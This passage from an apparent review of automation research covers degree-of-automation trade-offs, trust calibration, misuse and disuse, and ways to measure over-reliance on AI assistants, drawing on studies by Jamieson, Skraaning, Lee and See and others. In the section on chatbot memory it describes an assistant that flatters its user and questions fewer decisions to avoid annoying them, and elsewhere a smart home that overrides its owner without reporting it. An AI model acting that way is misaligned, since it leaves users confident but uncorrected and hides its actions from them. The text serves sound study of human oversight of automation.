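Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four that used other people, such as pilots or air traffic controllers, and found hardly any sign of the trade-off. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. None of the three that measured situation awareness found a loss. Only one tested how people performed when they returned to manual work, and it found no effect. But one of these experiments had six participants and another had three per condition, so they could have missed quite large effects.

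Jamieson and Skraaning then tested the trade-off themselves in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised system supported them at four degrees of automation, starting from manual work. The failure was a valve that didn't close. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Workload didn't change, and neither did how well the crews dealt with the failure.

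The crews' own impressions were less favourable. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives statistics for what appears to be the same experiment. The rise in awareness was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Effects were clearer (p = 0.01 or less) in the operators' ratings of how well they cooperated with the automation and how far they felt out of the loop, and these agreed with the trade-off. An earlier experiment with a similar procedure system found that more automation made routine work faster but had no effect on workload, awareness or the handling of failures. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and didn't have to use the system.

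Wickens and colleagues made five criticisms of the nuclear experiment:

- The valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. An aid for managing faults may well help people manage a fault, and more automation may help them more. The trade-off is about what happens when the aid itself fails.
- The awareness measure asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
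- Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, even though these addressed the research question most directly.
- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any such effects outside the laboratory are trivially small. They had already defended the awareness measure in their 2018 presentation, saying it had detected differences between scenarios and worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

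The criticism about sample size seems right, because finding no difference among eight crews is compatible with both no effect and a fairly large one. Each crew also met a stuck valve in every scenario, so the later failures can't have been much of a surprise. The rise in awareness is harder to dismiss, because a small sample doesn't explain why an effect would be the opposite of what was expected. But operators rated the readings after each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened, so the measure may not reflect what they knew when the valve stuck.

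Both sides have a point about what counts as a failure. Wickens and colleagues are right that a stuck valve doesn't test what happens when an aid misleads its user. But *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), also by Skraaning and Jamieson, uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can work as designed and still do the wrong thing because a sensor has given it a false reading. The same would happen at the refund desk if an assistant applied the 60-day rule perfectly to an order date that somebody had entered wrongly.

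Wickens and colleagues also note that aviation accident reports often mention lost awareness and related problems. These reports show that experienced professionals do lose track of automated systems, sometimes with terrible results. They can't show that a lower degree of automation would have made this happen less often, because they leave out the flights where the crew noticed in time.

### A larger experiment on return to manual work

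Because the samples in this dispute are small, a larger experiment is useful, even one with students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students act as air traffic controllers in a simulation, 102 in each of two conditions. Their job included spotting pairs of aircraft that would come too close together and moving one of them.

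In the lower-degree condition, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would have passed each other safely, so the participant still had to judge which ones to separate. In the higher-degree condition, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. The two conditions therefore fell on opposite sides of the proposed boundary. The three half-hour scenarios contained 30 conflicts in total, and the software missed the same six in both conditions.

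Participants with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations, usually considered a small to medium effect. But they resolved about as many of these conflicts as the lower-degree group did (p = 0.14 for the difference). The lower-degree group raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely. It also tended to report more workload and engagement with the task, though neither difference was clearly significant.

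Every three minutes the simulation paused and participants rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Griffiths and colleagues used these ratings to predict how well each person would handle the next missed conflict. When people's workload rose one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the conflict. They were 1.40 times less likely to resolve it after a one-point rise in fatigue, and 1.36 times more likely after a one-point rise in trust. These relationships did not differ reliably between the two degrees of automation.

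People recovered worse when they felt busier than usual, which complicates the trade-off because the usual explanation is that people with too little to do disengage from the task and then recover badly. If more automation reduces workload, it might help recovery in that way while harming it in another. The trust ratings are also a reason for caution, since an earlier experiment by the same group found that people who came to trust the automation more were then slower to step in.

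Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so their experiment can't show whether a loss of awareness caused the delay. The software also missed one conflict in five. Participants soon knew that it made mistakes, which is very different from the seventh run with the robot arm.

### How rare failures have to be

Even if the trade-off is real, more automation may still be worthwhile, depending on how often it fails and how serious the failures are. As an invented example that fits the trade-off, suppose that a team using an assistant with a low degree of automation scores 80 out of 100 in routine cases and 70 when the assistant fails. With a high degree of automation, the same team scores 95 and 40.

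The high degree gains 15 points in each routine case and loses 30 points in each failure. If p is the share of cases in which the assistant fails, the high degree does better on average when

15 × (1 − p) > 30 × p,

which is true when p is below one in three. Very few people would use an assistant that failed that often, so on this count the high degree wins easily.

But a point lost in a failure may matter more than a point gained in routine work. A slightly better-worded reply pleases a customer a little, while a wrongly refused refund may lose the customer for good. If losses in failure count tenfold, the condition becomes

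15 × (1 − p) > 300 × p,

and the threshold falls to 15/315, or about 4.8%. An assistant that got one reply in twenty wrong would now be just on the wrong side of it.

The calculation treats the score in failures as fixed, and it probably isn't. If people watch less closely as failures become rarer, the score of 40 will fall as the assistant improves. At a score of 10, the high degree would lose 60 points in each failure, and the threshold would be about 2.4%. Cutting the error rate from 4% to 3% could then turn the high degree from the better choice into the worse one.

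### From breakdowns to plausible mistakes

All of these experiments involve machines such as aircraft, robot arms and power plants. A text or code assistant can break down in the same sense, for instance when the service goes offline and the support worker has to write every reply by hand. The worker notices this immediately, and a programmer notices almost as easily when code crashes on running it.

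More often, the output is plausible but wrong, like the polite letter refusing the refund or a program that runs without error messages but adds the tax twice. The user then has no signal to take over and can recover only by noticing the mistake. The robot arm with the wrong coordinates is the closest match among these experiments, because the orange line looked as trustworthy on the seventh run as on the first six. Experiments in which the automation stops leave out this difficulty, so they may underestimate the harm from failures in text and code.

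The idea of situation awareness carries over fairly easily to support work and programming. For the support worker, it means knowing the order, the fault and the rule that applies. For a programmer, it means knowing what the code does, why it does it that way and what a change is likely to break. An assistant crosses the proposed boundary when it supplies repaired code instead of explaining why the program fails, because it has then chosen the repair for the programmer. A full draft of a refund reply also crosses it, even though the worker can edit every word, because the draft already contains a decision.

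A twelve-second delay matters much less at a support desk than in air traffic control. For most written work, the user just needs to catch the mistake before it does harm. The closest measure Griffiths and colleagues had was the share of missed conflicts that people resolved, which did not clearly differ between the two degrees of automation.

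## Trust and how it changes with the degree of automation

How closely a support worker reads the assistant's letters depends partly on how far the worker trusts it. The usual definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research about trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A worker who already knows which refund rule applies, and only wants the letter typed, has little need to trust the assistant to get the rules right.

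Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it does it. The worker has seen the assistant apply the refund rules correctly two hundred times.
- Process is how the automation works. The worker knows that the assistant looks up the order date and checks both the 30-day and the 60-day rule.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether people are using it for that. The worker believes that the shop installed the assistant to help customers faster.

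If the worker then hears that management wanted to pay fewer refunds, trust might drop even though the assistant's record hasn't changed. Trust that rests on several of these bases tends to be steadier than trust that rests on one.

New users have no record of performance to judge a system by. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators trusted the automation highly from the start because they had read a description of what it was for. Someone opening a chatbot for the first time similarly knows little more than what the company says it is for.

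### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is something the user does, so either can occur without the other. A worker with forty customers waiting might send a draft they doubt because there is no time to write another. A colleague might be confident that a draft is right but still rewrite it from scratch because they enjoy writing.

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, note that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. According to Lee and See, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention if circumstances allow. Other things also affect the intention, especially self-confidence. Operators who are confident in their own ability and have little trust in the system tend to work by hand.

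Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The correlation across people was on average quite low, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Changes in one person's trust over time may still matter a good deal for how much that person relies on automation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which an equation for how trust changes over time accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance on an automatic controller. For example, a cautious worker might always check an assistant's work more than a colleague does, but still check it less each month as their own trust grows.

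Programmers have come to use AI tools more and trust their output less. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports both trends in a survey of more than 49,000 developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% were using the tools or planning to, up from 76% a year earlier, while 46% distrusted their accuracy and 33% trusted it. These figures don't show how many people accept output they distrust, because a programmer who tests every line also counts as a user.

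A questionnaire and a record of behaviour measure different things. Someone can rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and still read every word of the assistant's output. If a log shows that a worker sent a draft unchanged, researchers can't tell from it whether the worker trusted the draft, had checked it carefully or was in a hurry. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to look at behaviour, for example by giving people wrong output and seeing who accepts it.

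Trust questionnaires also differ. One common scale has six items about trust and six about distrust. Scores on it are only weakly related to scores on a scale built around performance, process and purpose, so trust scores from two experiments may not measure the same attitude.

### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also say trust has poor resolution if it hardly changes when capability changes a lot, as when an assistant's error rate falls from 20% to 2% and the worker trusts it about as much as before. Trust lacks specificity if the worker has one general level of trust for everything the assistant does. A worker with more specific trust might believe the assistant about order dates but not about whether a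 leak counts as a fault, and might be more careful for a while after a software update.

Specific trust probably becomes harder to develop as the degree of automation rises. A worker who gets a full draft can see the order date, the rule and the decision, but a worker whose agent reports "Refund refused, customer informed" has only the outcome to judge.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for bad uses of automation, which are misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, and here Lee and See cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers. Abuse is when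 designers and managers automate a job without regard for how people will perform in the work that remains. Bainbridge's operator, left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, is an example.

Overtrust often leads to misuse, but a worker who does not trust the assistant at all may still misuse it by sending a wrong draft in a hurry. Making that worker more suspicious would not help much.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley explain that designers often forget how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose the shop adds a warning that catches 90% of wrong replies but also flags 5% of correct ones. If 1% of replies are wrong, then out of 1,000 replies it will flag nine of the ten wrong ones and about 50 of the 990 correct ones, so only about 15% of the warnings are justified. Workers will soon learn to click past them, even though they catch most mistakes.

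### Reasons to expect more trust or less

People who hand over more of a task have more to lose if it goes wrong and fewer chances to correct it, which ought to make trust harder to earn. They also have more to judge. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that when an agent sends an email, the user has to consider whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether the email is correct. However, people may monitor automation less once they trust it highly. Lee and See think trust can then keep growing despite occasional faults, presumably because users don't notice them.

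The stage of automation also affects how trust recovers after a mistake. A worker who ignores an assistant that displays the order date can still notice, over several weeks, that the date is always right, but a worker who has switched off an agent that pays refunds cannot see how it would have performed. Trust in the agent could therefore stay low long after its developers have fixed the fault. According to Lee and See, this feedback between trust and use can push people to extremes. Those who start with slightly more trust use the automation, see it work and trust it more, while those who start with slightly less keep working by hand and never find out that it works.

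Trust depends on the kind of mistake an assistant makes as well as its size. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. A worker can allow for an assistant that always gets the postage wrong by the same amount, but it is much harder to work with one that occasionally picks the wrong refund rule for no apparent reason. Language models tend to make this unpredictable kind of mistake.

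*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combined results from 30 studies. Characteristics of the automation had a medium-sized effect on trust (0.53 standard deviations), and characteristics of the person had a similar effect (0.49). These figures are averages over many characteristics, so they don't show whether a higher degree of automation raises or lowers trust. Finding that out requires an experiment that varies the degree of automation.

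### A smart home that overrules its owner

Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation*, ran such an experiment online. Participants moved around a simulated living room and used a virtual phone to control the lights, television, blinds and air conditioning. The home worked at one of four levels:

- Level 0: it only obeyed commands.
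- Level 1: it also gave information or suggestions, such as a warning about high energy use.
- Level 2: it proposed actions and waited for the user to click "Yes".
- Level 3: it acted by itself. The user could not stop it, and it did not explicitly report what it had done.

The team also varied how often the home's actions conflicted with the user's. In a strong conflict, for example, the user turned on the lights and the home turned them off to save energy. Some participants experienced at most one weak conflict, while others experienced several. Afterwards, they filled in the 12-item trust questionnaire.

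Halvachi and colleagues conclude that conflicts damage trust more at higher levels of automation. The effect of automation level on trust did depend on the amount of conflict (p < 0.001), and the fully automatic home fits their conclusion best. With little conflict, people's trust in it was not reliably different from their trust in the home that only obeyed (p = 0.18), but with repeated conflict they trusted it less (p = 0.03). The pattern was reversed for the home that asked first. People trusted it less than the home that only obeyed when there was little conflict (p = 0.02), but there was no reliable difference when conflict was repeated (p = 0.43).

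The average trust scores from level 0 to level 3 were 6.71, 5.12, 6.35 and 5.83, so trust did not fall steadily as automation increased. People trusted the level 1 home, which only gave information and suggestions, the least. Constant notifications may have annoyed them, since the energy warning in one version appeared every 30 seconds. But the frequency of automation had no significant effect on trust overall, which counts against that explanation.

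A conflict also differs at each level of automation. If the home asks first, the owner can refuse and keep the lights on, but a fully automatic home turns them off anyway. It isn't clear what would count as a conflict in a home that only obeys commands. The experiment may therefore show that people resent being overruled when they can't do anything about it, which is narrower than a general effect of automation on trust. The worker at the refund desk would feel the same resentment if an agent cancelled a refund the worker had just promised to a customer.

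The evidence is fairly thin. Halvachi and colleagues collected 324 responses, but after removing rushed and inconsistent ones they analysed only 128, or about 16 for each combination of automation level and conflict. Each person experienced only one combination, so the study did not observe anyone's trust falling. It found only that the groups with more conflict reported less trust. The researchers do not claim that their results are valid beyond their simulation.

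### Trust in unchecked summaries

CoSLR is an AI research assistant for systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the studies on a question by a documented method. Language-model agents draft the research questions, search terms and final report, but the researcher must approve the search, choose the papers and approve the report before the work can continue. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, use CoSLR for about 15 minutes.

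Respondents rated how far they trusted the summaries and reports "without additional human checking" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.02. Although the system was designed around human checks, 22 people (34.9%) reported high trust (4 or 5) in its unchecked output.

Users learn little about a tool's performance in 15 minutes, so these ratings may largely reflect opinions they already held. People who expected CoSLR to save more time also tended to trust it more, with a modest correlation of 0.30, and Islam and colleagues suggest that a general attitude to AI could explain both answers. They did not measure the summaries' accuracy, so we can't tell whether a rating of 4 was overtrust. Some participants may also have taken "additional" to mean checking beyond the required approvals. In addition, 69.8% of participants wanted more opportunities to intervene by hand, which doesn't suggest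 that they were eager to stop checking.

### Trust over the course of an essay

Both of those studies measured trust once, at the end. *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) measured it repeatedly during a writing task. The 302 participants, all native English speakers, had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with a chat assistant beside the text editor. They could ask the assistant for anything from background facts to a complete draft. After each exchange, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the assistant to support them and how confident they were of completing the task alone (their self-efficacy).

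On average, participants' trust in the assistant rose by 0.111 points per exchange, and their confidence in themselves (self-efficacy) fell by 0.115. Over the average session of 4.67 exchanges, the gap between the two shifted by about one point. According to Lee and See's account, such a shift will make people more inclined to rely on the assistant.

Most participants' trust was stable, which the averages don't show. Park and colleagues counted a change only if it reached two points, and by that standard trust was stable for 76.5% of participants and rose for 15.6%. Those whose trust rose had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for the stable group. This difference is partly due to the scale, because nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can gain two points. Self-efficacy was less stable. It fell by at least two points for 27.5% of participants, and for another 10.9% it fell that much but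 recovered.

The experiment did not compare degrees of automation directly, because everyone used the same assistant, but participants chose how much of the writing to hand over. Those whose self-efficacy fell asked for direct edits more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable. They also used more of the assistant's wording and ideas in their essays and felt less like the author. Participants whose trust rose asked for information more often than the rest, but did not ask for significantly more drafts or edits.

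Park and colleagues suggest that writers judged the assistant by how fluent its text was, because an essay has no single correct answer to check it against. Each smooth paragraph then counts, to the writer, as another success. If so, trust could rise without the writer learning whether the assistant's facts were right. The experiment can't confirm this, since it did not vary or measure accuracy, and it covered only one session.

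The average trust rating of 6.00 out of 7 is not directly comparable with CoSLR's 3.02 out of 5 because the questions were different. A writer can fully trust an assistant to be helpful and still intend to check whatever it writes.

### A theory built for fixed machines

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that the theory of trust in automation explains only part of how people respond to chatbots. Researchers developed that theory for systems that do bounded tasks and produce results that are fairly easy to measure. A chatbot's behaviour is open-ended, and using one can turn into a continuing personal relationship. A chatbot with memory also changes in response to its user. Companies also design many chatbots to draw out responses other than trust.

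Fabes and colleagues imagine two people who each tell a chatbot about a plan and get some gentle pushback. The first is young, pays for the chatbot as a research tool and has used it 800 times. They take the pushback as a useful reality check and trust the chatbot more. The second is older and lonely, has read alarming news about AI, and has had 80 interactions with a companion chatbot. They take the same pushback as a cold rejection and trust the chatbot less.

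*Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) uses an invented example and presents no new data. But it cites a meta-analysis in which the known influences on trust predicted it least well for chatbots, so trust in chatbots seems to be partly unexplained.

A defender of the older theory can answer that Lee and See allowed for much of this. They list personality, organisation and culture among the influences on trust, describe trust as ultimately an emotional response, and say that it changes with use. They also note that people may attribute motives to machines that speak. On their account, the two users see the same performance but differ in how readily they trust and in what they think the chatbot is for.

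The chatbot's memory is harder to reconcile with Lee and See's model, in which trust affects how much people use a machine, and so what they find out about it, but doesn't change how the machine works. Suppose a refund assistant adapts to each worker, and one of them gets annoyed whenever it questions a decision. The assistant might question fewer decisions, and the worker might trust it more just as it became less useful for catching mistakes. Fabes and colleagues describe a similar loop with flattery, in which the user's confidence grows but their accuracy doesn't. Researchers could still check whether this worker's trust was calibrated, but they would have to test the assistant as that worker had shaped it, and test it again later.

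Calibrating trust also requires a standard of success. A refund letter has one, because the customer either is or isn't owed the money, and the older theory works well there. It is much less clear what it would mean for a lonely person's trust in a companion chatbot to match the chatbot's capabilities.

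## Reliance and over-reliance, and how to measure them

A support worker's reliance on the assistant is whether they accept, edit, check or ignore its output, however much they trust it. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, or accepting it when the worker would have done better without it. Under-reliance means rejecting output that is right, or working without help that would have improved the result.

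People who accept wrong output usually do worse than they would have done alone, but not always. Suppose a new worker who has never heard of the 60-day rule accepts a draft that wrongly refuses the kettle refund. This worker would have made the same mistake without the assistant. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) would count this as over-reliance because the worker adopted a wrong output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) would not, because it applies the term only to people who follow AI advice on problems they would solve better on their own.

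Neither definition counts accepting correct output without checking it as over-reliance. A worker who sends 200 correct letters without reading them has not over-relied on any of them, though they will also send the next incorrect one if they keep doing this.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias and complacency are two explanations for over-reliance, although people often use all three terms for the same thing. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition of automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice, as when the worker refuses the refund because the draft is a refusal. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, if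 the customer mentions that the kettle gave them an electric shock and the assistant doesn't mark the message as urgent, the worker may treat it as an ordinary return.

According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions of complacency require that a person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. These definitions depend on a standard for how much checking is enough, and nobody has one for a refund desk. If the assistant gets one letter in a thousand wrong, reading every letter may not be worth the time.

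The two explanations overlap, since a worker can miss the electric shock either by taking the assistant's silence as a sign that all is well or by not looking at the message. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats them as related causes of misuse, with a lack of attention central to both. Which matters more probably depends on the degree of automation. When the assistant writes a full draft, the obvious danger is a commission error, in which the worker accepts a faulty draft. Complacency is the bigger concern when an agent reports only after acting, because the worker's only job is then to monitor it.

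*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors when they are multitasking or near the end of a shift. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* counted both kinds of error when prescribing software gave wrong guidance, and found that neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly affected either.

### Three tests that disagree

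Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three ways in which researchers decide that people accept too much:

- **The acceptance test.** The user accepts output more often than the assistant is right.
- **The discrimination test.** The user accepts wrong output more often than right output.
- **The switching test.** This covers only cases in which the user and the assistant start out disagreeing. The user over-relies if they drop their own right answers for wrong advice more often than they drop their own wrong answers for right advice.

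Suppose the assistant recommends granting or refusing a refund in 100 cases and is right in 80. The worker accepts 76 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The worker over-relies by the acceptance test, having accepted 90 recommendations when only 80 were right. But the discrimination test shows no over-reliance, because the worker accepted a larger share of the right recommendations (95%) than of the wrong ones (70%).

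Both tests have serious weaknesses. The acceptance test ignores which recommendations the user accepts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a user who follows it two-thirds of the time. The user's accuracy could be 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations, or 33.3% if they reject only right ones. The discrimination test has the opposite problem, because a worker who approves everything unread passes it by accepting 100% of the right recommendations and 100% of the wrong ones.

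The switching test requires knowing what the worker would have decided alone. The table gives assumed initial answers for two workers, both of whom accept 76 right and 14 wrong recommendations. Whenever a worker's initial answer matches the assistant's recommendation, the worker keeps it.

| | New worker | Experienced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the advice | 70 | 90 |
| Wrong, and the advice was right | 20 | 6 |
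| Of these, corrected | 16 (80%) | 2 (33%) |
| Right, and the advice was wrong | 10 | 16 |
| Of these, dropped | 4 (40%) | 10 (63%) |
| Right after seeing the advice | 82 | 82 |

The new worker passes the switching test, because 40% is less than 80%, but the experienced worker fails it. The other two tests give both workers the same result, even though the assistant raised the new worker's score from 70 right answers to 82 and lowered the experienced worker's from 90 to 82.

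Researchers usually report the switching test as two ratios, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = own wrong answers corrected ÷ own wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = own right answers kept ÷ own right answers that met wrong advice

A user fails the test when the two ratios add up to less than 1. The new worker passes with 0.80 + 0.60 = 1.40, and the experienced worker fails with 0.33 + 0.38 = 0.71. Someone who approves everything also narrowly passes, with 1 + 0 = 1, so it is better to report both ratios than only whether the user passed.

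The ratios leave out every case in which the user and the assistant agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from those cases, because the user may simply have kept their own answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used measures of this kind, and another ten used an older approach that counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Each worker over-relied 14 times by the older approach, but the newer one gives four times for the new worker and ten for the experienced worker.

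Twenty of the 22 studies had people answer before they saw the advice, which makes the measurement possible but also changes the task. A support worker who has already decided to pay a refund is likely to notice a draft that refuses it, but might not notice if the draft came first, as it does with most writing assistants. These experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance on full drafts.

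### How common over-reliance is

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and could revise their estimate after seeing an AI's. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold only 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, a net loss of nine right answers. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 out of 560. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate when the AI was wrong must have been higher.

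*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice (under-reliance) more often than they followed incorrect advice (over-reliance). The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it may have missed some automation bias.

Studies may disagree partly because their participants differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all had experts doing tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find it with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had little reason to examine the advice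 carefully.

Overall scores can also hide over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance on the AI's advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on their format. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. This difference was not significant, so the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

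### Text that the user edits

All three tests assume that the user either accepts or rejects an answer that is right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that with generated text, people can keep one part and reject another, ask for a new version, or put the assistant's idea in their own words. Many texts also have no single correct version.

In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) had 200 people write short stories and 400 write pitches for a camera, half of them with an AI assistant. Of those with the assistant, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked for at least one complete draft, but they rarely submitted a draft unchanged. We would therefore learn very little about their reliance on the assistant by asking whether they "accepted" the draft.

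Researchers can instead measure how much of the assistant's text remains in the final version. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) uses the share of characters in the final essay that came from the AI. It also records the share of suggestions that the writer accepted, but calls this a coarse measure because writers can later change or delete what they accepted. Jo and Raghavan looked for runs of words that had appeared in the AI's output before they appeared in the writer's own prompts. The runs were ten words long for the stories and three for the shorter pitches. Most people kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little. Among the pitch writers, the median share was 87% for those whose bonus depended on quality and 67% for those whose bonus depended on originality.

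These measures describe how much text people adopt, which is not the same as over-reliance. A support worker might rewrite nearly every sentence of the kettle letter to make it friendlier but leave in the mistaken refusal of a refund. That worker has over-relied on the text despite adopting very little of it. Another might catch the mistake and change only the words that refuse the refund, adopting almost all of the text.

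### Similarity measures and a reflective editor

Even a writer who copies nothing from an AI assistant may write something closer to what it wrote. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) tested this with 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion. The suggestion was a complete answer to the question in the analytical task and a bullet-point outline in the creative task, which was to rewrite the final scene from another character's point of view.

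Welzel and Vincent compared every response with the AI suggestion for the same task, including the responses of people who had never seen it. Two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words anyway, so these unassisted responses provide a baseline. They used four measures:

| What the measure compares | Without suggestion | With suggestion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in common | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
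| Words together with their grammatical class | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning, as a language model represents it | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

The word-overlap measure divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. "The customer gets a refund" and "The customer gets no refund" share four of six words, so these opposite decisions get a fairly high score of 0.67.

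The differences in the table are small, and Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory. Most of the effect came from the analytical task, where three of the four measures rose significantly. In the creative task, only similarity in tone rose significantly. This could be an effect of the degree of automation, with a complete answer influencing writers more than an outline does. But each kind of help was given in only one of the tasks, so the task itself could also explain the difference.

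Writers' own reports showed a different pattern. Of the 37 who said they had used the suggestion, 22 had received the outline and 15 the complete answer. An outline may guide a writer's choices while leaving few traces in the wording.

All the suggestions were accurate, so the experiment can't show whether writers over-relied on the AI by accepting errors. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption". They think it becomes a concern when, for example, writers don't realise how much the AI has shaped their text, when the text misrepresents their views, or when the task was meant to test their own reasoning.

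Welzel and Vincent then built an editor that makes adoption visible. The writer pastes in any AI output they have consulted, and bars beside the text show how similar the draft is to it, updating as the writer types. Four students tried it. One noticed a bar jump after pasting some text and another tried to push the bars down, but a third concluded that they could rely on the AI more. With four people and no comparison group, the trial demonstrates the idea but doesn't show that it works. A writer can also lower the bars just by swapping in synonyms, and Welzel and Vincent warn against treating low similarity as a definition of good writing.

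Planting errors is a more direct way to measure over-reliance on AI-written text. In a reliance drill, an investigator makes the AI perform badly, for example by instructing it to make a mistake, and watches what users do. A shop could wrongly apply the 30-day rule in a few drafts about faulty goods and count how many refusals the worker fails to correct, as long as it stopped those letters before they reached customers.

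### Advice made to be wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model that the researchers had chosen because it nearly always got these questions wrong.

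In one experiment, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could ask it for advice. The share declined without AI ranged from 17% to 44% across experiments, but advice always brought it down to 6% or less when no money was at stake. It made little difference whether people had to ask for the advice. In two otherwise similar experiments, the share fell from 32% to 2% when advice was available on request and from 35% to 1% when it appeared automatically.

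People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Without incentives, accuracy was 27.5% for people working alone and 9.2% for people with AI. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Since the groups were otherwise alike, the AI must have led some people to give a wrong answer when they would have been right alone. This is over-reliance even by the strict definition, which requires that the user would have done better without help.

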